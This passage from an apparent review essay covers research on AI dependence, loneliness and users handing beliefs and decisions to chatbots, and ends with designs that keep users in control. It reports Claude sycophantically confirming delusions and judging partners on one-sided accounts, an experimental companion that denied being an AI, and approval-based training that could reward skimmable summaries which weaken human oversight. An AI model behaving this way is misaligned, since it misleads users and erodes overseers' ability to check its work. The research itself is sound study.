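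For people who use AI mainly for work, the trial suggests that the social harm comes from the many small questions they no longer ask other people. This harm looks small for each person but could be larger for those who have used AI for years. People with older ChatGPT accounts had larger falls in loneliness, while daily time spent on AI made no difference. However, long-standing users may differ in other ways.

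Participants knew which group they were in, and giving up AI for two weeks may have prompted some of them to make other plans. Those who managed it earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results, but the adjustment can't fully make up for the missing answers.

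Two weeks after getting AI back, people who had gone without it for two weeks were still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and autonomous, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the period without AI. They said they were using AI less, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages or time spent. The same gap between what people say and what they do makes Shi and colleagues' preference figures hard to interpret.

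The trial is also a rough test of dependence, because it shows how people coped without AI. On average, people's emotional state did not worsen, and 81% of those in the two-week group who finished the study kept to the rules throughout. So most of these regular users could apparently manage without AI for two weeks. But everyone had agreed beforehand to give it up for $40 a week, which probably kept out the people who would have struggled most.

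### Chatbots as company

Conversations with a chatbot can make people feel better at the time, but it is less clear whether they provide lasting relief from loneliness. Li (2025) tested this in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote a short journal entry. Li had designed Sam to give consistent support based on research into good relationships.

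UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that chatting with the chatbot Sam worked no better than writing in a journal. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The human partners were new to the same university and might become real friends, an advantage that no design could give Sam. A student who spends the evening with a chatbot gives up that chance of friendship. For someone with nobody to text, the comparison between Sam and the journal is more relevant.

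Studies of people who already use companion apps find more worrying patterns but can't establish causes. In research published in *Nature Human Behaviour* and described by Stanford University (2026), Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues found that intense use of chatbot companions went with lower well-being among people with few real-world contacts, especially when companionship was their main reason for using the chatbot. Although confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being, people who were more willing to share sensitive personal information with the chatbot tended to have lower well-being, perhaps only because unhappy people have more to confide.

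Following users over time helps to show whether companion use or low well-being came first. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used a companion intensely at the start tended to do so later. Their early use had almost no direct link with their later well-being after accounting for their initial well-being. It was indirectly linked to slightly lower later well-being through continued intense use (−0.06 on a standardised scale), which suggests that any harm comes from keeping up the habit. The results leave out anyone who tried a chatbot and gave up.

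A year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries comes closest to describing a loop. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, which may in turn have made them lonelier. If both links are causal, loneliness and chatbot use could keep reinforcing each other even if the company did nothing to encourage it. But the researchers observed who chose to use chatbots rather than assigning people to use them, so an event such as a divorce could have increased both loneliness and chatbot use.

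### The dispute over addiction

Some users say they are addicted. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments from such users. One had deleted the app several times but always reinstalled it, and said that doing anything else made their chest hurt. Another had dreamed of relapsing and woken up afraid that they had broken a streak of days without a chatbot.

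Shen and colleagues compared these accounts with a well-known list of the components of behavioural addiction by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. Of the 334 entries, 197 reported symptoms:

| Symptom | Share of the 197 entries |
|---|---|
| The chatbot dominated the person's thoughts or behaviour | 55% |
| Use conflicted with other parts of life | 32% |
| The person tried to cut down and failed | 23% |
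| The person felt bad when unable to use it | 19% |
| The person used it to change their mood | 14% |

Griffiths also lists tolerance, the need for increasing use to get the same effect, but it is not among the symptoms Shen and colleagues counted.

Shen and colleagues found three types of use behind the accounts. The largest, with 125 cases, was escapist role play, in which people became absorbed in stories they created with the chatbot. Some of them had long struggled with excessive daydreaming, which the chatbot made more vivid. In 86 cases, the person had formed a bond with a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. Only 13 cases involved what they call the "epistemic rabbit hole", a compulsive pursuit of information and ideas. All three types depended on people getting exactly what they wanted with very little effort, which Shen and colleagues compare to having a genie.

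Critics object that there is too little evidence of serious consequences or impaired functioning to speak of chatbot addiction. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* cites a related warning from Ciudad-Fernández, Von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) that using the language of clinical addiction may present ordinary behaviour as an illness. For example, the most common symptom in the Reddit accounts is that a chatbot dominates the user's thoughts. This may be a sign of addiction, but a new hobby, a good novel or a love affair can also dominate someone's thoughts.

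Shen and colleagues accept that over-diagnosis is a danger but argue that ignoring real problems also harms people. Their best evidence is the reports of neglected schoolwork and repeated failure to stop, because enthusiasm alone doesn't explain them. But the researchers searched for posts using words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and included only people who said they had the problem. The accounts can therefore show what severe cases feel like, but not how common they are or whether a clinician would agree with the diagnosis. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder normally requires impaired control and continued gaming despite harm over 12 months, and a Reddit post rarely contains enough information to judge whether someone meets a standard like that.

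The experiments so far fit addiction only partly. As in addiction, Kirk and colleagues found some people wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. But a stronger dose of a drug usually increases dependence, whereas the most relationship-seeking chatbots put people off. They also found no direct harm to well-being, and think displacement may be a better description, with the chatbot taking time from activities that would do people more good. A person can be dependent in this milder sense without being an addict, and the remedy may be as simple as having somewhere else to go.

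### Dependence that comes from saving effort

Few young adults who consider themselves dependent on AI use it for companionship. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 74 of 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 agreed that they were dependent on AI, and only five of the 74 said they used it for companionship. The dependent group differed from the other users in having a stronger wish to make life easier and to improve their own abilities. One needed AI before starting any project. Another, a programmer, had noticed their coding skills fading but felt that spending hours on a problem unaided was no longer worthwhile.

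Existing questionnaires detected little of this. On average, even the self-described dependent users disagreed with statements such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots", and most firmly rejected the idea that they couldn't bear to lose access. The questionnaires may measure the wrong thing, since several draw on research on addiction and emotional dependence. The participants may also have used "dependent" loosely, to mean that they used AI a lot and felt uneasy about it. Removing AI for two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations, particularly if the researchers also tested what people could do without it.

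Emotion still played some part for these users. Validation was the only one of 15 design features that clearly separated dependent users from the rest, and dependent users said it somewhat increased their use. Some turned to a chatbot when no one was available or to avoid bothering other people, and one felt unable to get over a strong emotion without it. Practical and emotional dependence can therefore both grow from the habit of asking the chatbot first.

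### How common emotional dependence is

Far more people seek emotional support from AI than depend on it. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, 33% had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4% did so daily. Shi and colleagues cite a survey in which about 25% of American users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports in which such conversations made up roughly 3% of all use. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, average emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

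OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. If that rate still held, about 1.8 million of 1.2 billion weekly users would show these signs. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in method can alter the estimate considerably. Both the models and the users have also changed since then.

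This estimate is more than a hundred times lower than the 26% of young adults who called themselves dependent. The young adults were not a representative sample, but the figures differ mainly because they measure different things. OpenAI looked for signs of attachment in what people wrote to ChatGPT. A student who can't start an essay without it may never write anything affectionate, so this count could miss her.

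## Handing over beliefs, moral judgements and personal decisions

Besides signs of attachment, a company can search its records for people who ask a chatbot what to believe, who is in the right and what to do next. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues looked for such people in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for users like the man who gets his daily plan from a chatbot.

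### Situational disempowerment

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. Values here are lasting principles that guide her in many situations, not passing preferences.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade him that the land is degraded scrub when it is a forest with endangered species. Or he might know the facts but, under pressure he doesn't notice, adopt the view that economic needs should override protecting the forest. Or he might keep both his facts and his values but, short of time, ask the chatbot to write his public comment, which then fails to express his position. A chatbot that pressured a supporter of the project into opposing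 it would disempower him just as much.

This definition concerns what happens to a person, not what they are capable of. The man could still have written his own comment. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. This excludes much of the harm to learning in the experiments on fractions and coding. Deference does not count in itself either.

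The researchers could rarely tell a user's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare the chatbot to a doctor, who could disempower a patient because he controls her access to medicines and shapes her understanding of her illness. Whether he does depends on whether he acts in what the patient considers her best interests. Likewise, a conversation has this potential whenever a user hands over a moral judgement, even if the chatbot gives the verdict she would have reached herself. The user is actually disempowered when she adopts a distorted belief or judgement, or acts against her values.

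### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Claude did nearly all the reading. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with no real bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion:

| What the user might hand over | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
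|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude leaves a minor error uncorrected | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks for its opinion | The user regularly treats it as the arbiter of right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Actions | The user asks for input on small decisions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across different areas of life |

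Opus also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating Claude as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries. Claude described each relevant conversation, software grouped similar descriptions, and Claude then summarised each group. The quotations in these summaries illustrate what users said but are not their exact words.

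The researchers compared the ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one severity level. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level for everything except severe cases. The first screening also excluded about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone through.

### Rare overall, common in relationship advice

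Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry severe potential for distorted beliefs.

Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. If the process wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that severe cases are rare than of their exact rate.

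The rate also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with roughly 5% for health and for society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40% of all use, the figure was below 1%. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone asking whether to end her marriage.

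The researchers found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations (about 700 in the sample) and actions in 0.018% (about 270). They found no such signs for value judgements. They could detect these cases only when the user gave some sign within the same conversation, such as regret. A woman who sent Claude's message to a friend and lost the friendship would not be counted unless she returned to the conversation and said so. The researchers therefore think the true rates are probably higher, although misclassified conversations could have made the estimates too high.

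### Scripts and verdicts

In conversations that put a user's beliefs at risk, the user usually arrived with a suspicion or a grand idea, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on that agreement. Claude seldom made anything up. Most of these conversations escalated, and in the worst ones Claude agreed that a network of people was spying on the user, or that the user was a prophet. The most common subject, though, was what somebody else was thinking or feeling.

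Users who handed over moral judgements nearly always asked outright for a verdict, such as whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Although Claude had heard only one side, it called partners toxic or narcissistic and sometimes told the user to leave, and users rarely argued.

Delegated actions were the most common of the three once the researchers included moderate cases, with about 13,200 conversations summarised, compared with 7,900 for value judgements and 7,200 for beliefs. In one group of these conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, choosing even the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Users accepted the messages with few or no changes and immediately returned for the next one. In most conversations, the decisions users brought did not become more consequential as the conversation went on. The transcripts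 can't show whether the same users had once written such messages themselves.

In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had written or coached, and many regretted it immediately. One illustrative quotation reads "It wasn't me," and another user wished they had listened to their own intuition. By contrast, most people who had acted on false beliefs kept believing them. Regret is the clearest sign of harm in a transcript, but users who are still deceived are the least likely to express it.

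These summaries probably make the conversations sound worse than they were. Anthropic warns in its appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that its summarising tool tends to "assume the worst", partly because the tool's instructions favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour. The tool may describe simple agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common a behaviour is, and to use the summaries only for illustration. The percentages in *Who's in Charge?* come from fixed categories, so they are more reliable than its most vivid passages.

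Sorting conversations into fixed categories can also produce errors. Among the conversations Opus flagged as cases of users treating Claude as an authority, the second most common type was the reverse, with the user as master and Claude as servant.

### Users rate these conversations highly

The researchers applied the same disempowerment ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs up, for all three kinds of distortion and in every subject area.

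Conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs also scored above average. Conversations with signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted scored well below average, unsurprisingly, since expressing regret was one of those signs.

A company that trained a chatbot directly on these ratings might therefore teach it to take over more of its users' decisions. Companies usually train on the scores of a preference model instead, so the researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. They invented 360 conversations to draw disempowering answers from a chatbot, such as a ruling on a moral question that the user could have worked through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches of these.

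Disempowering replies became neither much rarer nor much more common as the batches grew. Larger batches gave the preference model more alternatives to choose from, so these replies should have become rarer if it tended to score them lower than other replies, and more common if it tended to score them higher. On this evidence, ordinary preference training doesn't push a chatbot strongly towards disempowering people, but it doesn't reliably discourage it either.

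The test has two weaknesses. The conversations were artificial, and Claude decided which replies were disempowering. It sometimes scored identical advice differently depending on whether the reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot could learn to add the phrase without giving users any more control.

### Help, relief or manipulation

Suppose a woman tells Claude that her partner reads her messages and controls her money, and asks whether this is normal. Claude says it is abuse and that she should leave, and she gives the reply a thumbs up. If her account is accurate, she may have got help that nobody else had offered. A second user gives a thumbs up because he is exhausted by an argument and relieved to have any verdict. A third doesn't mention that he started an argument with an insult, and gives a thumbs up because he is delighted to hear that he did nothing wrong. Opus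 might flag all three conversations, and the three ratings would look the same in the data.

"Manipulation" is a strong word even for the third case, because the man asked for agreement and supplied the misleading account himself. But his approval isn't evidence that Claude helped him. Conversations that left people with false beliefs also received above-average ratings, so at least some of the approval in the data must come from people Claude had misled.

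Approval of scripts and verdicts is harder to interpret, because people often rate a message before they know how the other person will take it. The researchers also couldn't see how the same user would have rated a reply that asked what she wanted, so they can't say that users prefer being told what to do. They accept that the ratings may reflect a real wish to defer. If so, a chatbot that answered every request for a decision by asking about the user's values would frustrate many people who know what they are asking for.

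Asking users to rate the same advice again a few weeks later would help separate these explanations. Relief would probably have faded by then, while advice that really helped should have produced a noticeable benefit.

### A rise without a clear cause

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year but stayed below 10%. It rose most sharply around June 2025, roughly when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were released. The increase continued for months, though, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump.

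People were also bringing more personal subjects to Claude, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those subjects as well. Users may have started to trust Claude more, or to feel more comfortable telling it about their troubles. The people giving ratings may also have changed. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people had reason to complain about them, so personal conversations could have become a larger share of the rated sample even if ordinary use stayed the same.

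The dependence loop would also produce a rise. The researchers could not test that explanation because they analysed each conversation separately and did not follow the same users across conversations.

Claude's users may also differ from other people, and other chatbots behave differently. The researchers published their rating instructions so that others could repeat the study elsewhere. The closest thing to a follow-up so far, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), also comes from Anthropic. It found that in about 6% of conversations from March and April 2026, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Relationships were also the riskiest topic in the December study. In a stress test built from conversations that had gone wrong before, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about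 relationships half as often as the previous version, so the December rates may not apply to newer models.

Outside researchers have had some access to the same kind of data. Anthropic (2026) also reports that in Shao and colleagues' study of how people work with Claude, more than half of the conversations involved handing over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Shao and colleagues weren't looking for disempowerment, so their result is not a replication, but it suggests that people don't reserve important matters for themselves.

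### Do people act on the advice?

Transcripts end before most people act, so researchers have to ask them later what they did. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute in which a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Most talked to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies.

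Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The figure was 62% even among people with the most severe problems, and above 60% for high-stakes advice, meaning advice that was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming to carry out.

Those figures should be compared with the 59.5% of the comparison group who also said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions, presumably about things like gardening or guitar practice. Some people may say yes out of politeness, or because they did something vaguely similar. The advice was also mostly sensible, and a filter replaced the few replies that might have caused harm. Following good advice to see a doctor doesn't make someone less autonomous. But people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests they weren't only doing what they had already planned.

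The trial also collected something close to the delayed ratings missing from Claude's thumbs-up data. People who had followed advice about a personal problem said it made them feel better, but no more than people who had followed advice about a hobby. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, and by the follow-up the two groups did not differ in well-being. Luettgau and colleagues tested only one conversation per person, so they can't say what happens to someone who asks for advice every day. But their result gives little support to the view that people approve of personal advice because it does them lasting good.

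*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) followed 992 people through five daily conversations with a chatbot about relationships. Participants became slightly more willing to act on the chatbot's advice with each session, and came to see it as more competent and useful. In two of the three groups, they also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking any of these people.

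This would be an early form of the third step of the dependence loop, in which taking one problem to the chatbot makes a person more likely to take the next one there too. But every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effects from those of answering the same questions repeatedly. Comfort with asking people did not fall in the group whose chatbot had read a questionnaire about the participants in advance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that such a chatbot seems more like a machine and so is a less natural substitute for a friend, but they didn't test this.

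### Small shifts in values

Finding no distortion of value judgements in the December sample is weak reassurance, because people don't usually say so when their values change. An experiment can measure such a change directly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Before writing about the second dilemma, some participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people reason without recommending a decision or promoting any values.

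Afterwards, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to their ties and duties to others. They shifted by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with people who had read the list, and all three chatbots moved people in much the same direction. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI.

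Even if a shift in priorities lasts less than an hour, someone could send a resignation letter in that time. A reader of the transcript might not notice anything wrong, because the chatbot had recommended nothing. But the experiment doesn't show that the new priorities were less authentic than the old ones. For someone who always puts her family first, the shift may be a needed reminder that she wants things too.

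Open argument can move people further. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgement on a moral dilemma after reading an AI-written counterargument. This may be a sign of open-mindedness, since refusing to be swayed by good arguments doesn't make people more autonomous. Their autonomy depends on whether they weigh the argument or simply trust its source. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests that trust plays a part, because an AI model that gives reasons can seem unbiased and knowledgeable about ethics.

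### People who hold back, and people who need it less

Many people seem to want more than agreement from an AI adviser. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers discussing everyday dilemmas. One adviser shared the person's values and recommended the decision they favoured. Another recommended the same decision for reasons the person cared less about. The third reasoned from the person's values but recommended the opposite decision, and people chose it most often, 40% of the time. They may have wanted to hear the best case against their own inclination from an adviser that shared their values.

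Participants were also wary of letting AI act for them. When they imagined using the advisers for new tasks, they rejected all three in 12% of choices about a consultation, but in 38% of choices where the adviser would act on their behalf. These choices were hypothetical, and participants had time to compare the advisers, which someone in the middle of an argument may not have. Still, the results are evidence against a general wish to hand everything over to AI.

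The best counterexample to the loop comes from *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026), which reports interviews with 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle difficult conversations. Several had turned to AI for a neutral opinion because their friends always took their side. Given how often Claude was sycophantic about relationships, some users who want a neutral opinion will find that AI takes their side too.

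But participants also said that they had become more empathetic and better at communicating. Wan and Hwang conclude that successful advice can make people depend on AI less, because they learn skills they can use next time without asking. Not everyone benefited, and some said that using AI had made them doubt themselves. These are all self-reports, and nobody tested whether the participants had improved. The participants mostly asked for a strategy and then chose their own words, whereas the users who regretted their messages had let Claude supply the words too.

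## Designs that keep the user in charge

Some people who use ordinary chatbots habitually ask for a strategy and then choose their own words. Designers have tried for decades to build tools that encourage this kind of use, or at least allow it.

The social critic Ivan Illich set out an early version of the idea in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). He called a tool convivial if people could use it easily, as often or as seldom as they liked, for purposes they had chosen. The telephone was one of his examples, because callers decide what to say. He also warned of "radical monopoly", in which a tool displaces every other way of meeting a need. Cars do this when they reshape a city until walking is impractical.

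A chatbot is convivial in that people can use it for almost any purpose, but less so in that its maker can change it overnight and most users can't alter how it works. It could also gain a radical monopoly if landlords and employers came to expect AI-polished letters, so that a tenant who wrote her own would look careless.

### Direct control or software that acts for the user

In 1997 two computer scientists, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes, publicly debated how much people should do for themselves on a computer. Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, in which people act on things they can see. Faraji et al. (2025), in *Designing Effective LLM-Assisted Interfaces for Curriculum Development*, list his four requirements:

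- The thing the person is working on stays in view.
- The person acts on it physically, for example by dragging it, without typing complex commands.
- Each step is quick and reversible, and its effect shows at once.
- The person can recognise the available actions without learning a special language.

Shneiderman's laboratory built FilmFinder, which let people search a display of films by moving sliders for features such as year and length. Maes thought that people faced too much information and too many tasks to handle everything this way, so she wanted software that would learn a user's habits and act for them. Her email agent tracked how a user dealt with messages. It suggested an action when its confidence passed one threshold and acted alone when it passed a higher one, and the user set both thresholds.

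Maes and Shneiderman were closer than their positions suggest. Maes agreed that users needed to understand and control their agents, and Shneiderman accepted automation behind the interface if the visible controls stayed predictable. They still disagreed about whether people should hand decisions to software whose behaviour they couldn't fully predict.

### The user who only approves

AI agents have reopened this debate because they do far more than sort email. Many systems let the user pause or override the agent. But *MAESTRO* (2026), a paper on combining chat with graphical interfaces, points out that the agent in these systems still acts by default and the user steps in only at set points.

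In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this arrangement leaves people approving work they can't judge. A user has to pursue her own goal while checking the agent's plan, its choice of tools and the possible side effects, all of which appear faster than she can read. After enough requests for permission, she stops paying attention to what she is approving. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

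The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled, then leaves them to take over in the hardest cases. Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If a company counts approvals as success, a tired user's quick approvals reward the model for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those summaries make the next approval quicker. This is the last step of the dependence loop, with approvals in place of messages.

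Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback as a possibility, and they report no new experiment. Some of their evidence for lost skill is also weak, including the small study of brain activity during essay writing. But their argument about approval doesn't depend on users losing skills over time, because a user who can't follow an agent's work can't oversee it even at the start.

They suggest that agents finish a sensible unit of work and then show the changes together. A tenant whose agent is preparing a complaint could then review one finished letter with its attachments instead of approving a dozen requests to open files. Users could also record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could plant known errors to find out whether reviewers catch them. That would test oversight directly, but it requires monitoring staff, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that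 an employer could reuse the data to judge staff performance.

### Asking for the user's own attempt first

A chatbot can also withhold finished work until the user has made a start. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 398 people who wrote a short essay on the four-day working week. In the main group, a chatbot based on Google's Gemini at first gave only guidance and questions, then offered to write text once another AI model had detected a position and a supporting argument in the person's draft.

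A second group got the same chatbot, but each person's writing feature unlocked at the time it had unlocked for someone in the main group, regardless of what they had written by then. A third group had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages on the same topic without using AI. Half of the passages contained errors.

| Group | Time writing | Time judging passages | Messages to the chatbot | Share of essay copied from AI |
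|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 min | 21.0 min | – | – |
| Ordinary chatbot | 23.3 min | 22.2 min | 3.4 | 47% |
| Unlocked by own attempt | 28.0 min | 17.4 min | 7.7 | 27% |
| Unlocked by timer | 27.6 min | 20.3 min | 5.4 | 25% |

People copied much less when the chatbot started with guidance. Requiring an attempt doesn't seem to have mattered much, because the timer group copied just as little, and 16 of the 60 people whose timer went off in time had written nothing by then.

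The requirement may explain why the main group judged the passages faster than the timer group. But Su and colleagues recruited the timer group later, and a software fault kept 14 of its 94 members from getting their unlock. All four groups judged about 62–66% of the passages correctly, with no significant differences in the planned comparisons. The people without AI did all the thinking themselves and still took 21 minutes, so making one's own attempt can't fully explain the faster judgements. Discussing the topic with a chatbot that asked questions may have helped.

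Writing took about five minutes longer than with the ordinary chatbot and required more effort, but the main group was not significantly more frustrated and its total time was about the same. Su and colleagues didn't test anyone's unaided writing afterwards, so they showed a change in how people worked but not a gain in skill.

### Hints and learning modes

There is stronger evidence for chatbots that give hints instead of answers. In the Turkish school trial, the tutor-style chatbot largely avoided the harm that ordinary ChatGPT did to exam scores. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that, over three semesters and across 7,200 students, AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes improved results in supervised, in-person exams. The instructors could also refine the tools as they went, so their knowledge of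 where students go wrong may explain much of the improvement. This approach takes instructors' time, which a general product can't easily replace.

The major AI companies now offer learning modes that anyone can use. OpenAI introduced Study Mode in ChatGPT in July 2025. According to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), Study Mode asks questions and gives hints step by step, while Google's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks the user's understanding. Anthropic has a Learning Mode for Claude. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that, in dozens of test conversations, all three often gave answers away, relied on multiple-choice questions and missed what a student was confused about. The test was informal, and the companies have since replaced the models.

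The essay experiment gives limited evidence on whether people choose such modes, because its chatbot used instructions written to trigger Guided Learning. Once the chatbot could also write text directly, 46 of 98 people in the main group and 33 of 60 in the timer group used that option at least once, and some of them went back to the guidance. But guidance was the default, and most of the main group's drafts already had an argument by the time direct writing became available. A student facing a blank page and a deadline may choose differently.

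Contractor and Reyes describe a larger trial of Guided Learning in Sierra Leone. The trial assigned 48 mathematics classrooms with 1,763 students either to use the mode in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. Researchers can use this design to measure how well the mode teaches in a classroom, but not whether students would turn it on themselves. To study both, they could give students the same chatbot with the mode off by default, on by default or locked on, and later test all of them without AI.

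### Friction in every exchange

Design friction is a deliberate step that slows or limits use so that the user contributes or reflects. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six kinds. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50–80 words: one with each design, one with an ordinary ChatGPT interface and one without AI. Participants rated their sense of ownership on a five-point scale, and later tried to recall what they had written and to pick out their own sentences.

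| What the design required | Ownership compared with ChatGPT | Recalled more? | Recognised own sentences better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | +1.9 | Yes | No clear difference |
| Draft an answer before seeing the chatbot's | +1.0 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Hold down four keys to read the reply | +1.0 | Yes | No clear difference |
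| Move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | +1.2 | Yes | No clear difference |
| Work with one sentence per reply | +1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Answer the chatbot's questions, with no answers given | +2.3 | Yes | Yes |

All six designs increased workload and time as well as ownership. People took about three minutes with ChatGPT and more than twice as long when they had to write long prompts. With no AI, they wrote faster than with any of the six designs, felt the most ownership, and had the best recall. By these measures, adding friction gave people some of the benefits of writing alone but took longer. Chen and Gero didn't rate the paragraphs, though, and the chatbot may have supplied ideas that people would otherwise have missed.

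The memory results suggest that where users put their effort matters. People who drafted an answer first could then adopt the chatbot's finished text, whereas those who got only questions had to write everything themselves. Hiding the reply made some people worry about losing it instead of thinking about the subject. Holding down four keys also takes two hands, so it would exclude some of the disabled users who gain most from AI.

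Participants found ways around the rules. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text back in. One participant who already had an argument wanted facts to support it and found more questions frustrating. Chen and Gero conclude that friction may work better if people can turn it on when it suits the task. The tasks took minutes and the sessions about an hour, so the study can't show whether people would keep using these designs or whether a stronger sense of ownership leads to more skill.

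### Disclosing a chatbot's strategies

Users can more easily resist being steered if they know the chatbot's goals for the conversation. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for about a month with a companion called Day. Before each session, one AI model read the person's chat history, updated a profile of them and set goals for the conversation. Another model then followed those goals in the chat. Day either kept probing a single topic or changed the subject as if "bored". Participants found the probing pushy and thought the changes of subject showed that Day had a mind of its own.

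In interviews afterwards, the researchers revealed the profile, goals and strategies. Some participants felt empowered, but for others, seeing these spoiled the experience. The researchers had also instructed Day to present itself as human, and when one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, it denied being an AI. This second deception may have caused part of the disappointment.

Yun and colleagues propose disclosing a chatbot's aims only when users ask, so that those who enjoy the illusion can keep it. They told their own participants about the chatbot's strategy only at the end and had no comparison group, so the study can't show whether knowing the strategy would have changed how people chatted. Disclosure may also do little by itself. In the experiments on flattery, telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't weaken its effect on their judgement. Users who learn that a chatbot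 is prolonging a topic also need a setting that makes it stop.

### Software that users can change

Illich's idea of a convivial tool goes further than settings, since it implies that people should be able to reshape a tool for purposes its maker never considered. Spreadsheets come close to this, because people with no programming training have used them to run shops, plan weddings and keep cricket averages.

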